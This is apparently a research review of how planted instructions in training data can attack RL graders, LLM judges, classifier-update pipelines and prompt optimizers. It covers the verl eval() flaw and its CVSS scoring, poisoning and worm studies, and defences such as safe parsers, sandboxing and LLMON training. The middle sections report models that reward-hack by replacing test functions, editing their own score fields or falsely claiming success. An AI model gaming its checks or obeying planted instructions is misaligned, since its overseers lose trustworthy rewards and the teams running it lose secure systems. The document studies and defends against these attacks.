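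In those runs, nothing with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. The untouched model was far below that level, because only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds. So the researchers had to add worthless answers to an earlier stage of training to get the effect.

A planted instruction is another way to raise $p$. Each step in the experiment had 256 rollouts. If the judge accepts the text 60 per cent of the time, reaching the threshold of 1.92 takes 3.2 rollouts containing that text per step. If the model obeys the planted instruction half the time, about 6.4 of the 256 rollouts must come from planted problems, which is one problem in 40, or 250 in a dataset of 10,000. This estimate is rough because the threshold comes from one small model, and a habit learned on planted problems would also have to carry over to clean ones. Still, it suggests that corrupting a model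 through its judge takes far more planted rows than reaching a host through eval().

Exploitation occurred only on problems that the untrained model usually failed. On those problems, a worthless answer that the judge accepted received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy problems.

The judges varied widely, and age and size did not fully explain the differences. One 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted a single punctuation mark as the correct answer to 63 per cent of problems. A specialised judge a third of that size accepted no string on more than 0.4 per cent of problems. Of two larger Qwen judges released in 2026, one accepted no string on more than 1.5 per cent of problems, while the other accepted the punctuation mark on 84.7 per cent. Lyu and colleagues recommend measuring both $p$ and $f$ before training. But a team that measures $p$ on clean problems would miss a planted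 instruction, which raises $p$ only on the rows that contain it.

### Pipelines that train on what a model writes

Other teams may use a model-written dataset after the training run ends, whereas a judge's mistake lasts only as long as the run.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a pipeline that updates a safety classifier. AI companies use these classifiers to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. In Rapid Response, a method Anthropic has adopted, a language model writes variations on each jailbreak that got through, and the company trains the classifier on them as examples of unsafe requests. The attacker in the study could only submit jailbreaks and had no access to the safe examples or the labels. Each poisoned submission still worked as a jailbreak, so it passed the pipeline's checks, but it also contained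 an instruction to the model that writes the variations. That model then wrote text of the attacker's choosing, such as harmless questions about law, which the pipeline labelled unsafe.

Eighteen poisoned submissions were enough to corrupt up to 1 per cent of the 6,000 training examples, because the pipeline turned each submission into about three examples. The retrained classifier blocked 98 per cent of questions about professional law, and all multiple-choice questions when the attack targeted those. Without the poisoning, it blocked almost none. Another version of the attack made the classifier miss up to 96 per cent of harmful requests that mentioned a particular subject. The poisoned unsafe examples never mentioned that subject, so the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of safety.

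This study follows the attack from a planted instruction to a damaged model more completely than any other pipeline study. The finished dataset contains ordinary law questions with the wrong label but not the instruction that produced them, so a team that searched it for suspicious instructions would find nothing.

The researchers tested two defences. Replacing the writing model with Meta SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained to resist injection, reduced the false alarms on law questions from 98 per cent to 0. Screening the submissions with another model was less reliable, missing 10.3 per cent of the poisoned submissions and flagging 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. When the screening model tried to cut the injection out of the submissions it had correctly flagged, it deleted everything in 35 per cent of them and left traces of the injection in 56 per cent. The researchers used fixed, handwritten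 injections and expect that an attacker who adapted to the defences would do better. They also used only Gemini models in the undefended pipeline, because GPT and Claude models refused to write variations on jailbreaks.

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline that changes a model's system message but never its weights. A language model called a prompt optimizer reads a batch of queries, the answers and their scores, then rewrites the system message to improve future scores. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 both answered the queries and rewrote the system message, over 50 rounds. The researchers measured how often it gave harmful answers to 300 harmful requests not seen during optimization. The rate began at 7 or 8 per cent.

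| What the attacker did | Access needed | Largest rise in harmful answers | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted harmful queries | Queries | None (a fall of 2 points) | 5% |
| Wrote false scores into the queries | Queries | 23 points | 30% |
| Wrote false scores, with harmful requests making up a tenth of the queries | Queries | 10 points | 18% |
| Replaced the real scores with ones that rewarded harm | The scoring system | 48 points | 54% |

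The false scores worked because the optimizer read the queries and the real scores together and confused the two. The attack starts from planted text, so it is an indirect prompt injection, even though a false score is not worded as an instruction. It has one step fewer than the attack on a judge, because the optimizer reads the planted text directly and the answering model doesn't have to copy it. The largest figure in the table comes from replacing the real scores, which is a different attack because it requires control of the scoring system.

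The proposed defence is to put markers around each query so that the optimizer can identify where it ends. This reduced the rise from 23 points to 7 without lowering the quality of the answers. Markers had failed to protect the judge in the 2023 experiment, but that judge was a much weaker model, and the text it read was written to imitate its markers. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between their results may be due to chance. Harmful queries alone, without any false scores, raised the rate by 18 points when the score measured correctness instead of the usual helpfulness.

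In some training systems, an attacker can write the training completions directly instead of getting a model to produce them. In decentralized GRPO, several participants train models on their own machines, share the completions their models produce, and train on the whole collection. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested an attack on this setup with four participants, one of them malicious, using 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and problems from GSM8K. The malicious participant knew the correct answers and submitted completions that had the right result but included an irrelevant phrase in the reasoning. Within 50 rounds of training, the phrase appeared in up to 100 per cent of the completions that the honest participants' models produced on held-out problems. In another experiment, the attacker trained the honest participants' models to state that 2 + 2 = 5, and the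 attack succeeded more than half the time after 20 rounds.

This happens because GRPO gives each completion a single advantage, which applies to every word in it. The grader checked only the format and the final answer, so the phrase shared the credit for a correct result. If a planted instruction asked for the same phrase, a model that obeyed and solved the problem would also get full reward. Every honest completion that solved it would get the same reward, though, so training would not favor completions with the phrase over those. The attacker in this study had an edge because it supplied correct answers that the other models often failed to find. As the honest models improved, the attacker had to contribute a larger share of the completions to get the same effect.

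Blagoev and colleagues proposed one defence for participants who train the same model and another for those who train different ones. If the models are identical, each participant can check whether its own copy would plausibly have produced the text it receives. This caught all of the completions with the irrelevant phrase but only 21.5 per cent of those with the false sum, since a small model might well write 5 by itself. If the models differ, an LLM judge can look for malicious content and set the reward to 0 for any completion that contains it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge caught 91.7 per cent of the completions with the irrelevant phrase and 95.2 per cent of those with the false sum, but it also slowed the honest models' learning. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could also address text to the judge, but they did not test this.

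### Can a planted instruction spread from one dataset to the next?

A model that rewrites old training problems, or writes new ones like them, may copy a planted instruction into the new dataset. Suppose a model is given Katy's problem, which includes a request to answer BANANA, and has to write a similar problem about tea. If the model treats the request as part of the format, the tea problem will contain it too, and the next model to train on that problem will read it as a prompt. If the model obeys the request instead, it writes only BANANA, which doesn't pass the request on and should fail any quality check.

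*Rapid Poison* provides evidence for one step of this process, because its planted instructions determined what went into the next dataset. The instructions themselves did not end up in that dataset, so the attack stopped there. No published case appears to show a planted instruction passing through several generations of training data.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises Morris-II, an experiment in which text copied itself between email assistants. The assistants stored the messages they read and drew on them when writing new ones, so a message with an instruction to repeat it could appear in an assistant's next email and reach another assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the text both copied itself and did its intended harm nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 64 per cent of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are old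 models in a controlled test, and nobody has observed such a worm in public email systems. Spreading through a dataset is also harder than spreading through email, because teams filter, merge and sample rows before training.

Poison can also spread through a model's weights, when the model learns something from altered data and then writes it into new data for other models. Liang, Ye and colleagues found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) that this hardly ever happens with ordinary poisoning. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on data with 2 per cent poisoned examples and had them answer thousands of normal queries. At most about 1 per cent of the answers contained the poisoned content, and usually far fewer did. A poisoned model produces that content only when a query touches on the poisoned topic, which was true of at most 0.24 per cent of the queries in the datasets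 they examined. Poisoning a larger share of the original data wouldn't help the attacker, who doesn't choose the queries.

The same researchers then hid the poisoned content inside normal answers on unrelated topics. The models learned to produce it almost anywhere, and it often appeared in more than half of the new data. A detector that looks for sudden changes in the text's predictability caught 87.2 per cent of the altered examples when the content was placed at random, but only 29.2 per cent when the researchers chose the places carefully and smoothed the surrounding wording. Liang and colleagues assume the attacker already controls the training answers, so this is data poisoning. To get the same result through prompt injection, an instruction in a problem would have to make a model write the content, and the team would have to keep those answers as training data.

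Rewriting could also clean a dataset. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a model rewrite every training example before use, guided by known harmless examples. But the rewriting model has to read the planted text, and in *Rapid Poison* the attack took over the model that rewrote the submissions. Whether the model removes a planted instruction or follows it therefore depends on how well it resists injection.

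A rewritten dataset with no visible instructions may still be harmful. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that picked up targeted social biases from innocuous-looking stories and code written by other models. Their scores on standard benchmarks didn't necessarily fall, so a team that checked only those scores could miss the biases.

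## How serious is the danger?

ZAST.AI, which found the verl flaw, and VulDB, which catalogued it, disagree about how serious it is. ZAST.AI's *verl math_equal() Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe eval()* gives it a CVSS score of 8.1 (high), while VulDB gives it 5.6 (medium). Both used CVSS version 3.1, so their scores can be compared component by component.

### Two scores for the same flaw

FIRST, the US non-profit that maintains CVSS, builds the base score from two parts. Exploitability reflects how easily an attacker can use a flaw, and impact reflects what the attacker gains. Both scorers treat the verl flaw as affecting only the system that contains it, and for such flaws the equations are

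$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

ZAST.AI and VulDB chose the same four exploitability ratings. The attacker can work over a network (AV, 0.85), needs no account on the target (PR, 0.85) and needs no help from a user (UI, 0.85). But the attack has high complexity (AC, 0.44) because success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Multiplying the four values and the constant 8.22 gives an exploitability score of 2.22.

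C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, or what the attacker can read, alter and shut down. ZAST.AI rates all three High, scored as 0.56 each. OSV, which publishes the ratings behind the 5.6 score, lists all three as Low, scored as 0.22 each.

| | ZAST.AI | VulDB |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Impact | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 | 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³) = 3.37 |
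| Sum | 8.09 | 5.59 |
| Score | 8.1 | 5.6 |

The two scorers agree about how hard the attack is. Their scores differ only in the impact ratings, because they disagree about what an intruder would gain.

The ratings they share are also debatable. ZAST.AI rates the complexity High but says exploitation isn't particularly difficult in practice, because a GRPO run produces 8 to 64 rollouts per problem and its test model complied on the first attempt. Rating the complexity Low would raise ZAST.AI's score to 9.8. However, one success on a chosen model doesn't establish a success rate, and an attack that depends on the model following the injected instructions fits FIRST's definition of high complexity. The user interaction rating could also change, because somebody has to choose the dataset and start the training run, and CVSS can count a process that a user starts as user interaction. Counting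 it would lower the scores to 7.5 and 5.0.

### Why version 4.0 gives both 6.3 and 2.9

The official record has also shown two different scores under the newer CVSS 4.0, although the flaw itself had not changed. The score is 6.3 in Lutra Security's copy of the record from 23 April 2026 and 2.9 in INCIBE's entry, last modified on 29 April.

The two scores differ because of a rating called exploit maturity, which reflects whether anyone has attacked the flaw or published code for doing so. If the rating is left blank, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) treats the flaw as already under attack. VulDB rated the flaw "proof of concept", meaning that a demonstration is public but nobody has reported an attack. The first record included that rating but gave the score for a blank one, and the revision corrected the score.

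Version 3.1 adds up two parts, whereas a version 4.0 calculator sorts each flaw into a class with a six-digit code, looks up the score for that class and sometimes adjusts it slightly. When exploit maturity is blank, the verl flaw falls into class 012201, which scores 6.3 in the lookup table published by Debian, a Linux distribution. With a proof of concept, it falls into class 012211, which scores 2.9.

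With all three impact ratings set to High, the same two cases score 9.2 and 8.2. The disagreement about impact therefore changes the score by 5.3 points under version 4.0 (8.2 against 2.9), more than twice as much as under version 3.1. A single credible report of an attack would also raise the 2.9 back to 6.3.

Such differences matter because security teams use scores to decide what to fix first. Vuln.today, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, recommends fixing a flaw in the high range within the week and one in the medium range within 30 days. The verl flaw's score of 2.9 is in the low range, so the site recommends only monitoring it.

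The site's AI-written analysis also misunderstands the attack. It describes an attacker who sends network requests to a verl service, and it recommends firewall rules to restrict access. A firewall that blocks incoming requests does nothing about text in a dataset the team downloads itself.

### What an intruder could reach from the grader

Code that runs inside a grader has the grader's permissions, so what it can reach depends on how the team set up the training host.

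| Target | What the intruder could do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Private files | Copy training data, source code and records of experiments | Which files the process can read |
| Credentials | Use the team's cloud storage and other online services | Whether the process holds the keys |
| Checkpoints | Steal the model's weights or replace them | Access to the storage that holds them |
| Rewards | Change the scores of later rollouts | Whether the scoring code runs in the same process |
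| Other machines | Run code elsewhere in the cluster | The cluster's internal controls |

Credentials may be the most valuable thing an intruder could steal, because they can keep working after the training job stops. A job often needs keys to save its results to cloud storage and to download models. Teams commonly pass these keys to the job as environment variables, which are settings that any code in the process can read. An intruder who copied a key could use it from another computer until somebody cancelled it.

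Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the software saves at intervals so that a run can resume after a crash. An intruder who could write to them could alter the model directly, whereas Guo and colleagues needed 200 poisoned rows and a full training run to give a model a backdoor. ZAST.AI points out that a tampered checkpoint would also affect everyone who later used the model.

Python lets code replace functions in the same process, so an intruder could swap the function that compares answers for one that always awards full marks. This could affect every reward in the run if scoring takes place in verl's controller process, but would affect only the compromised worker's rollouts if several reward workers share the scoring.

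An attacker could reach other machines through Ray, an open-source framework that verl uses to spread work across a cluster. Ray is designed to run code that one part of a cluster sends to another. Unless the team has added controls, an attacker who can run code on one machine may be able to use Ray to run it on the others.

This list supports ZAST.AI's impact ratings. FIRST rates confidentiality impact as Low only when the loss is limited or "the attacker does not have control over what information is obtained". An intruder who can run arbitrary code has that control, within the permissions of the process. FIRST also tells scorers to assume the reasonable worst case across installations, which for verl includes a grader running unrestricted on a machine with valuable credentials.

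VulDB gives no reason for its Low ratings, and it labels the flaw "critical" in the same entry that scores it 5.6. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), has disagreed with VulDB's impact ratings before. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 06/04/2022* (2022) includes a different flaw for which VulDB rated the loss of confidentiality None and the loss of integrity Low. NIST rated both High, and explained its confidentiality rating by noting that nobody had listed any limiting factors. The same objection applies to the verl flaw. Matching scores in several databases are not independent support, because Vuln.today lists VulDB as the only source of the verl ratings.

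The lower score suits some teams. CVSS lets each organisation adjust the base score to its own environment. A team whose grader has no credentials, no network access and few readable files could reasonably change the three impact ratings to Low, which would give an adjusted score of 5.6. If the same team considered any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability potentially catastrophic, the score would rise to 6.8 under FIRST's formula.

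ZAST.AI could also have given the flaw a higher score, 9.0, by counting damage to systems under separate access controls. It mentions that an intruder could move into the internal network, but it rates the flaw as affecting only the vulnerable system. That choice is defensible because FIRST tells scorers to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, and movement through a cluster depends on how its owner has built it.

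### What attackers did inside AI clusters

Attackers have broken into AI clusters by easier routes than through a grader. What they did there is the best available evidence of what someone might do after getting in through a grader.

The best-known cases are the ShadowRay campaigns against Ray servers that their owners had left open to the internet. Ray accepted jobs without requiring a login because its developers expected people to run it inside a trusted network, so anyone who could reach an exposed server could run programs on it. The attackers did not have to use a training problem or get a model to run anything for them.

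The security company Oligo reported the first campaign in March 2024. It found that the compromised machines held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other computers, and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack. The attackers had installed software to mine cryptocurrency and opened connections that let them send further commands. Oligo reported a second campaign in November 2025, in which the attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to spread their mining software across the machines in a cluster. They also limited the software's use of processing power, which made it harder to notice.

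These campaigns support the view that access to a training host is valuable, and they suggest that many intruders would want computing power and passwords more than they would want to change a model. They don't show that a planted instruction is a likely way to gain that access. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was closer to this kind of attack because it began with a malicious dataset, but it didn't depend on a model following any instructions.

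### The case for treating it as a minor risk

A CVSS base score does not measure how likely an attack is, so the danger could still be small even if the damage would be as severe as described above. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the vulnerable system is in whatever configuration the attack needs. A flaw that affects one team in a thousand can therefore score as high as one that affects every team.

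The verl attack needs many things to go right. ZAST.AI lists five conditions, which concern the type of problem, the choice of grader, the model's obedience and the exact characters in its answer. The planted row must also survive the team's selection and cleaning, and the training host must have something worth reaching. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a row has a 10 per cent chance of surviving preparation and a 20 per cent chance of then reaching the flawed grader. Suppose also that the model has a 30 per cent chance of complying at least once during the run, and that half of all teams leave the grader unrestricted. The chance of success against any one team is then

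$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.003$$

or 0.3 per cent. The number of exposed teams may also be smaller than ZAST.AI suggests. It gives the MATH dataset as an example of one that reaches the flawed grader, but in the older copy of verl's default settings described earlier, MATH goes to a different grader.

A second objection is that the attacker often has better options. Someone who controls a share of the training data can already poison the model, and someone who publishes a training environment can already run code on the machines of anyone who installs it. An attacker who mainly wants passwords could tamper with a popular software library, as happened with LiteLLM, without having to manipulate a language model.

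An attacker who plants text in a public dataset also risks being caught. The text stays there for anyone to find, along with a record of the account that uploaded it, and a single discovery could expose the whole operation.

Nobody is known to have used the verl flaw in an attack. In late October 2026, six months after the flaw was published, Vuln.today listed a public demonstration but no active attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had not added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities either. In April, the database entry *ByteDance verl grader.py math_equal sandbox* put the chance that somebody would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days at 4 in 10,000, using a statistical estimate called EPSS. In October, the estimate still rounded to zero.

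### How far the sceptical case goes

These objections are good reasons not to treat the verl flaw as an emergency for every user of the library, but they are less convincing reasons to leave a grader unrestricted.

The multiplication above gives the risk to one team, but an attacker who plants text in a public dataset may not care which team it reaches. If 300 teams used the dataset and each had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one success would be about 60 per cent. An attacker who writes a whole row can also meet some of the conditions deliberately rather than by luck.

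The argument about better options doesn't apply to contributors who have little access. Someone who posts a question on a maths forum influences one row of the dataset, and only if somebody later collects the question. That person can't install software on the training host or read the team's files. A successful planted instruction would give them control of a process on that host.

FIRST's scoring rules make the same distinction, because they count only the increase in access that an attack brings. Someone who can alter training data already has some power over the model's integrity, so a strict scorer might rate the additional loss of integrity Low. But poisoning the data doesn't by itself let the attacker read private files or shut down the job. With integrity rated Low and confidentiality and availability still rated High, the score would be 7.7, still in the high range.

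The absence of known attacks is evidence that the method isn't in common use. It is weaker evidence against rare or careful attacks, because a rollout in which the model obeys the injected instruction looks like any other wrong answer, and few teams would notice it. EPSS has a similar weakness because it relies heavily on signs of past attacks, and security tools that check network traffic for known attack patterns would detect little in a maths problem.

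### Models that exploit graders without an attacker

A weak grader can also cause problems when nobody has tampered with the data, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. In reward hacking, a model gets a high reward without doing the intended task. Reward tampering is a more direct form, in which the model interferes with the process that calculates the reward.

One experiment shows how quickly a model can learn this. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode, using a modified version of verl. The grader checked each program by calling a function named run_tests(), which contained the test cases. The researchers deliberately left a loophole that let the model's program replace this function by defining its own with the same name. The prompt included the function's name but not the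 fact that the model could replace it.

Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, and it discovered the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps. On separate test problems, 79 per cent of the trained models' answers failed the real tests but passed tests the models had written themselves. In another 14 per cent, the models solved the problem correctly and replaced the test function anyway. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never gave either kind of answer.

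Such a rare behaviour could take over because of how GRPO calculates advantages. At a rate of 0.09 per cent, only about 1.4 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts would contain an attempt. But if one rollout in a group succeeds by cheating and the other 15 fail, its advantage is about +3.87, while each of the others gets about −0.26. Training therefore makes a successful cheat more likely, but it does not do the same for obedience to an instruction planted for verl's matrix grader.

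To check whether the model was confused about what the function was for, the researchers tried other prompts, including one that made clear that defining the function would override the evaluation. The model still learned to cheat within 200 steps, although with a more detailed prompt it cheated only about 21 per cent of the time. They ran each variation once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The habit was also hard to remove completely. In one set of runs, the researchers knew exactly which answers involved cheating and excluded them from training, but the cheating rate still crept up to 0.9 per cent. Answers that solved the problem and also replaced the test function still counted as correct, so training continued to reward the habit behind the cheating. Penalising cheating instead kept the rate near zero.

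IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four further experiments, each with a different loophole. In the reward tampering experiment, models submitted code in a structured text file that also contained a field for the score. They consistently learned to change the score instead of solving the task. In another experiment, models reported whether their own answers were correct, and when checks were infrequent they learned to claim success regardless of the truth. Nobody had told the models to cheat. IBM Research also found that models could discover new tricks more quickly after learning one, and that training a second model on a cheating model's answers made the second one cheat more.

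This behaviour is much less serious than an attack on a training host. The LeetCode models replaced a function in a program that was supposed to run their code, and the IBM models changed a field in their own submission. No model in either experiment was reported to have stolen credentials or reached another machine. Doing so would not have raised the reward, so reinforcement learning did not encourage it. An attacker, however, can plant instructions for actions that serve the attacker but earn the model no reward.

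The two problems overlap when the reward is calculated in a process that can also execute the model's output. In verl's matrix grader, an answer that changed the comparison function could receive full marks, and GRPO would then reinforce it. A model would first have to produce such an answer by chance, which is much less likely in a maths problem than in a programming task where it already writes functions. Nobody has reported this happening in verl.

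ROME, the coding agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, went further than the models in either experiment. But it had a command line and other tools, while a maths model can affect the machine only through a faulty grader.

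## What stops the attack?

A training team can keep planted text out of its dataset, train the model to ignore it, restrict what the grader accepts, or remove the sink, which is the code that uses the model's answer unsafely, such as by executing it. The sink is the best place to start because it is usually a few lines of code that the team can read and change. A grader that never executes answers is safe from code execution even if the model always obeys the planted text, while data filters and model training only make the attack less likely to succeed.

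### Parsing the answer instead of running it

verl's matrix comparison could replace eval() with ast.literal_eval(), a narrower Python function that accepts only literals, meaning values written out in full, such as numbers, strings and lists. It doesn't look up names or call functions, so it can't run `print("hello")`. ZAST.AI's *verl math_equal() Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe eval()* recommends replacing both eval() calls with a single call to this function. OSV and Snyk list no fixed version of verl, so a team has to make the change in its own copy.

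A team could also write a small parser that accepts only numbers, fractions, commas and brackets. The two approaches treat some answers differently.

| Model's answer | ast.literal_eval() | Small matrix parser |
|---|---|---|
| `[ [0, 0], [0, 0] ]` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[-0.5, 3]` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[1/2, 3]` | Rejects, because division is not a literal | Accepts, as an exact fraction |
| `[1+1, 3]` | Rejects | Rejects |
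| `[√2, 3]` | Rejects | Rejects, unless the team adds roots |
| `["hello", 3]` | Accepts, as a piece of text and a number | Rejects |
| `[print("hello"), 3]` | Rejects without printing anything | Rejects without printing anything |

The fraction is the main cost of the one-line fix. literal_eval() raises an error on 1/2, so a correct answer could earn a reward of 0. The small parser avoids this with three rules:

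```
entry  = optional minus sign, number, optional "/" and a second number
row    = "[" entries separated by commas "]"
matrix = "[" rows separated by commas "]", or a single row
```

One problem in Eurus-2-RL-Data, the mixed maths and programming dataset mentioned earlier, has this reference answer:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -7 & 6 & -8 \\ 11 & -9 & 12 \\ 15 & -16 & 19 \end{pmatrix}$$

The grader would split this at the row and column separators and parse the model's bracketed answer with the three rules. It would then check that both have three rows of three entries and compare the nine pairs as exact fractions. It should apply the same entry rule to the reference answer, which an outsider may also have written. It should also reject any fraction with a zero denominator.

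Some correct answers will still use notation that the parser doesn't know. If the grader logs each rejected answer with the row that produced it, the team can see which notations to add. The log would also help detect an attack, because program code inside a matrix answer is a good reason to read the problem that prompted it.

Even a parser that runs no code needs limits on size and time. A fairly short but deeply nested string can make literal_eval() run out of memory or crash Python, and fractions with millions of digits take a long time to compare. The grader should reject overlong answers before parsing them. ZAST.AI's suggested code catches only ValueError and SyntaxError, but literal_eval() can also raise TypeError, MemoryError and RecursionError, so the grader should catch those too. An error handler can't catch a crash of the whole process, which is one reason to run even a safe parser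 separately from the training job.

The one-line fix doesn't work for the eval() call in handle_pi(), because literal_eval() rejects arithmetic such as 24 + 4 × 3.14159. That function needs a small calculator that accepts only numbers and the four basic operations. The code around the existing eval() call suppresses errors, which keeps a failed calculation from stopping the run but doesn't undo anything the expression did before it failed. QWED's 17 replacements suggest that a team should search the whole grader for such calls.

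### Why a list of forbidden words is weaker

A blocklist, which searches each answer for dangerous words before passing it to eval(), works only if its author has thought of every harmful string. Python has many ways to write the same operation, and anyone can test strings against a public grader on their own computer. An early step in verl's grader already raises an error, apparently by accident, on one character common in Python attacks, but ZAST.AI's test string still reached eval().

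An allowlist, such as the small matrix parser, accepts only specified inputs and rejects everything else. If the list is missing something, a correct answer usually loses its reward and the team can find the problem in the log, whereas a gap in a blocklist can let the attacker's code run.

Another partial fix is to trim eval()'s namespace, the set of names that an expression can use. With Python's built-in functions removed, `[print("hello"), 3]` raises an error because "print" is no longer defined. But an expression can still reach other parts of the running program through the references that Python values carry. Trimming the namespace also doesn't stop a calculation that is too large to finish.

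ZAST.AI also suggests allowing only digits, operators, brackets and commas in the extracted string that match_answer() returns. This filter would reject most algebra, because every answer passes through match_answer(), including formulas such as 6√11, which the model writes in LaTeX with the letters "sqrt". The filter would work better later, inside the matrix comparison, where a numerical answer needs no letters.

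### Isolating the grader

Graders for programming tasks have to execute the model's code, and a maths grader may contain an undiscovered sink. In either case, the team can limit what an attacker gains by running the grader in its own process, or preferably on its own machine, with only the access it needs.

The team has to clear the environment variables the grader inherits so that cloud keys aren't exposed. It should run the grader under a separate user account that can read only the grader's own files. It should also block all network connections except the channel that delivers answers and returns scores, and limit memory, processor time and the number of new processes. Grading machines should stay outside the Ray cluster.

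The grader's output needs a restriction too. Python programs often exchange results in a format called pickle, which can run code when the receiving program loads it. An attacker who controls the grader could use a pickled result to run code in the training job. If the grader instead returns a single number as plain text, the training job can check that it lies between 0 and 1 and discard anything else.

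Isolation would not stop an intruder from returning a false score. Starting a fresh process for each answer keeps one compromised rollout from changing the scores of later ones, but adds some startup time. Isolation also doesn't protect an LLM judge that follows instructions in the text it grades, because the harm is the false score the judge gives.

Sandboxes can fail. A container shares the host's operating-system kernel, so a kernel bug can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives stronger separation, but the software that runs it can also have bugs. Configuration mistakes are a more ordinary danger, such as a folder shared for convenience, a network rule left open, or a container started in privileged mode. ROME's commands got out of a sandbox that had network limits. For a maths grader, isolation therefore works best as a backup to a parser that runs no code.

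### What verl's sandbox covers

verl can send code to Sandbox Fusion, a ByteDance program that runs code in an isolated service and returns the result. verl's *Sandbox Fusion Tool Integration* describes two uses. One is scoring programming answers. The other is running code that the model submits as a tool call while it is still working on a problem. In the guide's example, the model calculates that someone who earns $200,000 with a 10 per cent bonus will make $220,000 in total, and has the sandbox check the sum. The verl project has since removed its built-in version of this tool, so teams have to write their own from the same pattern.

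Rule-based maths graders don't appear to use the sandbox. A Chinese-language walkthrough of verl 0.4.1, *【Verl源码分析(四)】Verl中使用sandbox进行训练* (2026), follows a training run on Eurus-2-RL-Data with Sandbox Fusion switched on, in which the programming answers go to the sandbox. An older version of verl's default scoring function passes prime_math only the model's response and the reference answer, not a sandbox address, so the matrix comparison runs on the training host.

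This gap covers most of the dataset. The sandbox would handle the 26,000 programming problems, about 5 per cent of the rows, but not the 455,000 maths problems. The matrix problem shown above is the walkthrough's example of a maths row. Its dataset name, "numina_olympiads", sends it to prime_math, and its reference answer is a matrix, so a bracketed answer would meet the conditions for reaching eval(). A team could follow verl's sandbox example correctly and still have the flaw.

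verl also makes it optional to isolate programming answers. *Source code for verl.trainer.ppo.reward* (Barroyer, 2025) shows that the program that loads the grader looks for a sandbox address in the settings. If it finds one, it passes the address to the default scoring function, with a default memory limit of 1,024 megabytes. If it doesn't, it loads the same scoring function without a sandbox and gives no warning. verl's older method runs programming answers in local processes, so a missing line in a settings file can cause the model's code to run on a training host again. A team should make the run stop if the sandbox is missing or unreachable.

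A custom scoring function doesn't receive the sandbox settings either, but it can call an outside service. Ding recommends making the function asynchronous, which lets other work continue while it waits for the sandbox. A team could send maths answers to an isolated grader this way, but it would have to build and maintain that service itself.

How much isolation slows scoring depends on the task. According to nano-verl's *Sandbox Fusion Example*, moving code checks to a remote sandbox can shorten the scoring stage by 10 to 30 per cent, though the example gives no measurements to support this range. The gain comes from the remote service's extra processors rather than from isolation. Comparing a maths answer takes very little time, so sending it over a network would probably take longer than grading it. If each request took 10 milliseconds and 16 ran at once, 2,048 answers would add about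 1.3 seconds, which is small compared with a training step that lasts minutes.

Programming tasks involve more requests because, in the walkthrough, verl sends the model's program to the sandbox again for every test input. A problem with six inputs needs six submissions of the same code, which sending all the inputs together would avoid. Slow programs are a bigger problem, since the tool guide's defaults allow 10 programs at once and 30 seconds for each. A batch of 256 programs that all hung would take 13 minutes to clear. The guide's design also doesn't cover recovery from failed components, so the team has to handle that.

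### Training the model to separate data from instructions

A defence inside the model could work with any grader, including an LLM judge. The usual approach is to mark outside text as data and train the model not to follow instructions in it.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more developed versions. LLMON is a markup format from IBM Research that puts each instruction and each piece of data in a labelled block. A separate execution block names the instruction to follow and the data to use. Six reserved tokens mark the boundaries. Ordinary text can't form these tokens, so planted text can't easily imitate the end of a data block. This works only if the team's software never converts text from a row into a reserved token.

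The researchers trained two Granite 4.1 base models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples in this format. Many examples contained extra instructions not named in the execution block, and 130,000 contained an injection that the model had to ignore. They compared each model with one trained on matching data in an ordinary chat format.

| Test | 3B, chat format | 3B, LLMON | 8B, chat format | 8B, LLMON |
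|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections in task text that succeeded | 100% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Injections in tool output that succeeded | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Average score on maths benchmarks | 75.2 | 73.3 | 84.1 | 79.6 |

These are large improvements, but the first two rows show results for published attacks. When IBM's security team generated its own variations, 15 to 20 per cent of indirect attacks still worked against the LLMON models. The lower maths scores would also matter to a team trying to train a better maths model.

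Deciding where to put a training problem is harder. If it goes in the instruction block, the model is supposed to follow it, so LLMON has no boundary to enforce. When the security team put attacks in the user's own instruction, the models resisted only 33 to 37 per cent of them.

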